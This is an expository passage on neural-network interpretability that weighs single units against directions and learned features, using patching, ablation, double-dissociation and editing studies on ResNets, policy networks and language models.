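Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching along directions, and they discuss what further evidence it requires.

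The dispute matters less for a single unit, because patching one unit doesn't change the others in its layer and so cannot activate an inactive unit there. But when the unit is compared with the full direction, an illusion that inflates the direction's score will make the unit look like a smaller part of the concept than it is.

### Channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) carried out much of this programme on a convolutional residual network that moves through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

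About halfway through the network, the team picked out 11 of 128 channels by eye because their activations were high where the cheese was. The concept is a location, so each channel's grid of activations encodes it, and averaging the grid would destroy it. They then replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the place was the same. The 11% is as important as the 40% because it measures how much the channels affect the decision through something other than the cheese's location.

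The team also compared these channels with 11 random ones, this time measuring the average change in the network's move probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had more effect when the cheese had moved. The difference is small, and Mini and colleagues admit that it is smaller than their hypothesis predicts. Most squares in a maze offer little choice, which probably reduces the average difference.

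In one experiment, the team set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to 5.5, and the network often headed for the matching part of the maze. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead to it. Averaged over all targets in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all 11 channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The team tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on one maze, and real cheese may not produce such a value.

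They also tried the equivalent of a full concept direction, the difference in all 128 channels between a maze with its cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A difference taken from one maze also worked in another, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. So in this residual network, one channel does influence behaviour, but at least ten others contribute to the same effect.

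### Where a plan is readable and where it can be changed

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, mainly studied a recurrent network that plays it, but they repeated the work on a residual network with 24 blocks of 32 channels. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe's weights for a given answer form a vector across the 32 channels. Adding that vector at chosen squares should make the network act as if it had a different plan. The test levels had a short route and a long one, and an intervention succeeded if the player solved the level by the long route.

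In the residual network, the probes for boxes improved until about the tenth block, and those for the player's own moves until about the sixteenth. But interventions already worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate. So the layer where the plan was easiest to read was not the only place to change it, or even an especially good one. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a first plan early and then refines it, so an early change carries through. They had to multiply the directions by four to get these results, so the worry about unnatural values applies here too.

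Comparisons with random directions matter because a success rate can mean quite different things in two versions of the same experiment. In the recurrent network's third layer, the trained directions sent the player along the longer path in 98.8% of levels, while random directions of similar size did so in 27.8%. With boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

All these interventions act on several channels at once. They show that the residual network's behaviour depends on directions that carry the plan, but not whether any single channel matters.

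### Weak units, strong group

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* shows a group of units passing tests in both directions. The units are the face units in Topo-Omni, a model whose units are arranged on a sheet. Suppressing the most selective of them cut face identification to nearly zero, while the model still recognised bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification almost intact. Pushing 15% of the face units towards "face" was enough to make the model report a face for nearly every picture.

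Individually, the 339 units in the model's face region distinguish faces from other things only weakly, with a separation of 0.36, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60. Yet the model cannot identify faces without the group. The model is a transformer trained so that neighbouring units respond alike, so we should not expect an ordinary ResNet to gather its face units so neatly.

### Passing every test except the last

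Patching between two versions of one picture shows that the unit's value matters in that setting, but not that the value means "bed" in any other. To test this, we could insert channel 900's values from a picture of a bedroom while the network processes a picture of a beach.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied such a test to attention heads in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters. The heads had already done well on weaker tests. In Qwen, for instance, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about adding and subtracting times, which divided its probability by about 6.5, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Probes could identify the type of task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's normal activations over the question repaired 82% of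 the damage, while restoring them over the answer repaired 6%.

The 82% is a share of the damage the ablation caused. Unlike the shares for channel 900, it is not based on comparing two inputs that differ in a concept, so it can be high even if the head carries nothing specific to addition.

Quirke then patched the head's activations from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. If the head carried "add", this should have raised the log-probability of the answer that addition gives. It did rise, by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the activations came from another subtraction question. The patch had transferred something general about the question, and without the control it would have looked like evidence that the head carried "add".

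None of the eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the repair test passed this one. Quirke cautions that the full test covered only about eight of 15 combinations of model and task, and that a method can fail to transfer something that is there. The method did work in one easier case, where a direction already known to carry a task raised Qwen's success from 26.7% to 80.0% on questions that left the task unclear, but the same direction had no effect when the question explicitly asked for something else.

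For channel 900, the equivalent control would be its values from a bedroom without a bed. If those values raise the four-poster logit for the beach image as much as the values from the bedroom with a bed do, the channel carries something about bedrooms.

### Outcomes and the claims they support

The table assumes that the unit is informative about beds and that the researcher has checked the result on new pairs.

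| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Ablation does damage, but patching between the pair has no effect in either direction | The network depends on the unit for something other than beds |
| Patching has no effect in either direction, even with later blocks held fixed | The unit carries bed information that this behaviour does not depend on |
| Inserting the bed value works, but removing it does little | The network can use the unit, and other units can do the same job |
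| Removing the bed value works, but inserting it does little | The network uses the unit only together with other units |
| Patching works, but equal pushes to random units work as well | The layer is sensitive to disturbance |
| Patching works, and several other units restore a similar share | The unit is one of several carriers |
| The full direction restores most of the difference, but no single unit restores much | The network uses a distributed code, provided a dormant pathway does not explain the result |
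| The unit restores nearly as much as the full direction, and no other unit comes close | The unit is the main carrier of the concept at this layer |
| Patching works within pairs, but fails against matched controls in new settings | The unit matters in the original setting, with no evidence that its value means "bed" elsewhere |
| Patching works within pairs and beats matched controls in new settings | The network uses the unit's value as a bed signal across the settings tested |

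## What a single-unit finding says about where a feature is located

Even if channel 900 passes its tests and a ResNet-50 uses its value as a bed signal, the network may not store what it has learned about beds in that channel. "The bed feature is located here" can mean four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An observer can read the feature here | A good score on held-out pictures, with bedrooms that have no bed among the negatives |
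| The network computes the feature here | A difference between what this block adds when there is a bed and what it adds when there isn't |
| Later layers use the feature from here | An effect on the output from patching in values that real pictures produce |
| An engineer can change the feature from here | An effect on the output from values of any size, without damage to other concepts |

### One channel, four answers

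Suppose channel 900 separates held-out pictures that contain beds from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.97 after each of the three blocks in the last stage. An observer can then use the channel's activation at any of these three depths to predict whether a picture contains a bed.

The channel's average over the image is 0.5 without a bed and 2.5 with one. Suppose that 0.5 of this 2.0 difference arrives through the skip path and the first block adds the other 1.5. The second and third blocks add the same amounts whether or not there is a bed. The first block therefore computes three quarters of the signal, and the rest comes from the previous stage, where it was spread over many channels. The channel indicates beds as well after the third block as after the first, but the third block has only carried the signal forward.

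Patching in the bed value restored 30% of the difference between the four-poster and wardrobe logits, mostly through the direct path. The classifier and at least one later block therefore use the channel's value, though neither computed it. Patching in the full bed direction restored 85%, so most of what the network uses lies outside the channel.

An engineer can use this channel to push the network towards predicting "four-poster", but not to stop it from classifying a real bed correctly. The channel's weight for "four-poster" is 0.6 higher than its weight for "wardrobe". With a bed in the picture, the "four-poster" logit leads the "wardrobe" logit by 6.0. ReLU stops the channel from going below zero, so the engineer can lower its average by at most 2.5. That takes 1.5 off the lead through the direct path, and "four-poster" still wins easily. But the channel has no upper limit. Raising its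 average by 10, several times as much as a real bed does, adds 6.0 to the lead in any picture, even one of a wardrobe.

In real networks too, reading a feature and intervening on it can point to different locations. In the residual network that plays Sokoban, interventions on the plan already worked at the first block, although the plan became easiest to read many blocks later.

### Two functions in the same units

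A feature can also have a location that no list of units would reveal. Saha, Bergen and Khosla, in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such locations with a test from neuroscience called a double dissociation. In a double dissociation, damage to one part of a brain impairs speech but not vision, and damage to another part impairs vision but not speech. The two functions must then depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. The first result alone wouldn't show this, because vision may just be more robust than speech.

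They apply the test at three levels. At the unit level, the two parts are separate sets of units. At the orthogonal level, they are sets of perpendicular directions, which rotating the axes can reveal. For example, if one unit has the value a + b and another has a − b, removing either unit damages both a and b, but a 45-degree rotation gives each its own axis. At the linear level, the directions need not be perpendicular. For example, the invented units P and Q have the values b + f and b, where b is brightness and f is faces. No rotation puts brightness and faces on separate axes, but subtracting Q from P isolates faces.

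To find these directions, the team trains a matrix that turns a layer's activations into three groups of coordinates, one for each function and one for everything else. They then set one group to zero, transform the result back into the original units and let the network continue. The score is

index = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss)

where each loss is a drop in accuracy. One experiment used recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. These networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a cue for which of the two to report. The table gives the average accuracy of ten networks after linear separation.

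| Directions removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended losses are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so neither intended loss could be much above 37 points, and 0.28 is therefore closer to a perfect result than it looks. Units and rotated axes both scored close to zero in these networks.

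In the same networks, one direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion evidence, and another did about as well for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Someone who located motion by finding the single direction that best predicts it would therefore have picked one that the network can do without.

Another experiment used recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. The table gives the index for these two tasks in networks whose activation function was either softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, or tanh, which maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1.

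| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An index of 0.00 means that the larger unintended loss was at least as big as the smaller intended loss, so removing units can have an effect even when the index is 0.00. Anyone who looked only at units in the tanh networks would have wrongly concluded that the two tasks were inseparable. In the softplus networks, units already separated the tasks well. That is mildly encouraging for ResNets, since softplus resembles ReLU, but a small recurrent network with 11 tasks is very different from an ImageNet classifier.

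We should expect some of the rise from one level to the next, because the more flexible searches start from the results of the more restricted ones. But flexibility alone does not produce a dissociation. In the motion and colour networks, the real matrices scored 0.26, while random matrices that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.001 and matrices trained on shuffled labels scored 0.01. When one task included the other, or both relied on the same comparison, the linear index never rose above about 0.05. The clear result in the table therefore holds for two tasks that share no computation, not for tasks in general.

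Saha and colleagues extend their claim to vision and language models, but there they test retrieval and do not measure damage to behaviour. For vision, they rendered each of 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles and checked whether pictures that lie close together along the "style" directions share a style, and likewise for content. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours shared a style 16 times as often along the style directions as along the content directions, and shared content five times as often along the content directions as along the style directions. At the unit level, both ratios were about 1. ResNets were the main exception, with both ratios only about 1.2 in a ResNet-50 even with general linear directions. So the vision results concern what an observer can read from a network, and give almost no support for separate style and content directions in convolutional residual networks.

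### Units, directions or learned features

If searching single units can miss a feature's location, researchers need to search for something else. They could, for example, look for a direction that combines several units, or for a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

The basic argument for directions appears in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which uses the example of a network whose hidden units mix its inputs. If we test the units separately, the network does not seem to represent the inputs individually. But after a change of axes, each coordinate equals the corresponding input, so the negative result came entirely from the choice of axes.

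There is also evidence from a ResNet-50. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with learned directions in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, using 16,835 responses from 481 people. Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit or direction, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with them. People did consistently better with directions than with units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. To measure how far a direction d spreads over the p units of a layer, the team used

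alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of d's components and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The score is 1 for a direction along one unit's axis and 0 for an even mixture of all units. With four units, an even mixture of two of them scores 0.59. The directions in ResNet-50 were less aligned with units than those in VGG-16. The team attributes this to superposition, though a simple rotation of the axes would also lower the score.

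This is better evidence than a researcher's impression of a row of pictures, because participants had to apply the pattern to new pictures. But it still concerns only what strongly activates a unit or direction. The comparison also somewhat favored directions. For each unit, the team learned ten directions from the 300 pictures that activated it most, and kept the one that was most often the strongest among those pictures. A direction chosen that way would very likely be more coherent than the unit itself.

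The case for units rests partly on architecture, since ReLU acts on each unit separately, and partly on experiments. Bau and colleagues showed that rotating AlexNet's representation destroyed most of its matches with concepts. More recently, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that lets the language model Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to singular or plural subjects when all other components are replaced with their average values. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect performance, roughly the same number as with sparse-autoencoder features.

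Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than learned features for finding circuits, partly because they used the outputs of MLP layers. Those outputs are mixtures of neurons, with no nonlinear function acting on each coordinate. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the architectural argument well, but a circuit for a simple point of grammar still needed 200 neurons, which is far from one neuron per concept.

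Another advantage of units is that everyone who studies the same network will find the same channel 900, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained on that network may learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They recommend treating such features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

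The disagreement is less serious than the 30% figure makes it seem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur between runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the model's output. The unstable features have little effect individually, but together they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. Suppose a network represents the angle of a bed as a point in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 30 and 120 degrees. The two runs would share none of these features but would find the same plane, so only the plane would have a location.

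A layer may also have no single correct list of directions. For example, a layer might represent 1,000 kinds of animal as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. A later unit that compares sizes would read one attribute direction, while one that stores a fact about cats would read the cat direction, which mixes all 50 attributes. The cat unit's connections look complicated if we list the attributes, and the size unit's connections look complicated if we list the animals. Where a feature is "used from" therefore depends on which later computation we mean.

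In a convolutional residual network, it is sensible to start with single units because they are easy to test. But claiming that a feature is located in a unit requires comparing that unit with the best direction in activation space for the same feature. If an autoencoder learned the feature, the claim should also hold across several training runs of the autoencoder.

### Whether a location helps with editing

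In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a network stores something shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, could complete correctly. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added noise to the word "Paris" until the model no longer produced the answer. They then restored the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability this recovered. Separately, they used an editing method called ROME to rewrite one layer's weights so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

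Restoration and editing worked best at different layers. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between restoration success and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration result raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect might explain part of this. Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so little variation was left for anything else to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and the restoration result never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

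An edit in one layer may be able to override information that other layers contribute. In the earlier example of a four-block residual network, block 2 adds 2.0 to a channel when it detects a bed. An engineer could leave block 2 alone and rewrite block 4 to subtract 2.0 whenever the channel is high. The bed signal would disappear from the output, making it look as if block 4 had stored it. Restoration tests whether later layers can use a fact from a given location, while editing tests whether an engineer can change the fact from there. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a location unless edits elsewhere fail.

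Knowing the location may still help an engineer predict what an edit will do. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer, picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any one of five groups altered the top answer in a way that fitted the group's label, but changing the sixth, "state", did not alter it.

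Rescaling the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions that called for a capital. An engineer can therefore change the model's behaviour through this single neuron, but the result doesn't show that the knowledge of capitals is stored there, or that other neurons could not produce the same switch.

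### Monitoring, editing and removing a concept through one unit

Monitoring is the least demanding use of a unit, because it only requires that the concept can be read from the unit. The main difficulty is that the concept may be rare. If one picture in 10,000 shows a bed, even the bed unit described earlier, which fires on only 2% of other pictures, will give about 200 false alarms for every bed it finds. A probe that reads the whole layer will usually do better.

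A second copy of the concept can also make a monitor miss instances of it. Suppose photographs of beds activate unit a, drawings of beds activate unit b, and the next layer responds to either. A monitor on unit a will miss every drawing of a bed, even though the network recognises them all. Testing the monitor on more photographs would not reveal the problem.

Editing requires a unit whose value changes the output in the intended way and does little else. Such a unit is hard to find in the last stage of a ResNet-50. The classifier has a weight from channel 900 to each of the 1,000 classes, so raising the channel's average by 10 changes every logit by ten times the corresponding weight, even before the later blocks respond. If the channel also responds to tandem bicycles, an engineer who raises it to add a bed may also add a bicycle. She should check the effect on all classes and use the smallest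 change that works.

Removing a concept is the most demanding use, because it requires removing every copy that the network can use. If two units do the same job, as in the ablation example, setting one of them to zero doesn't change the output. An engineer who checks her work by reading that unit will conclude that the concept is gone, but the unit reads zero for every picture because she set it to zero, whether or not the network still has another copy.

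A better check first tests whether the network can still recognise many kinds of beds, including drawings and beds in unusual places. The engineer should then train a new probe on the rest of the layer and on later layers, because a later block may compute the signal again from pillows and headboards. If the probe still finds beds, a second copy might be in the layer where it found them. She should repeat the check after any further training, because a removed concept might come back, much as the damaged VGG-19 quickly recovered its accuracy.

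### After retraining

If we swap channels 900 and 12 throughout a stage, along with all the weights that write to and read from them, the network's outputs stay the same. So after retraining from a new random start, we have to look for a unit with the same role rather than the same number.

A unit for a concept in one model sometimes has a counterpart in other models. The CLIP models all had a unit for Donald Trump, but no other person had a unit in all of them. Rosetta neurons also recur in independently trained transformers, but they make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. So some concepts reliably get their own unit, but a concept unit picked at random may well have no counterpart.

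The answer also depends on how researchers make the comparison. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of one transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared the components each version relied on. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped substantially between versions when a fixed rule broke ties, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. To see why, suppose only three heads in each network score above zero, and the rule fills the other seven places with the lowest-numbered heads. The two lists could then share seven heads that do nothing in either network.

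Groups of connections overlapped much less than heads did, sometimes barely more than would be expected by chance. However, the versions differed in how many weights training had forced to zero, so the low overlap may not be typical of ordinary retraining.

A direct test for ResNets would be to train two ResNet-50s from different random starts, show both the same pictures, and find the channel in the second network that correlates best with channel 900 in the first. Two late channels can correlate merely because both networks learned the same labels, so the search should be repeated with the second network's axes randomly rotated, as a baseline. If real channels match much better than rotated axes, training tends to give the concept a unit of its own. If they match equally well, the concept may recur as a direction, but it landed in a single unit by accident in one training run. The matched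 channel should also pass the same patching test as the original, since two channels can respond alike but affect the output differently. Without such a test, anyone who retrains a network should assume that a monitor built on channel 900 no longer works, and search for the bed signal again.
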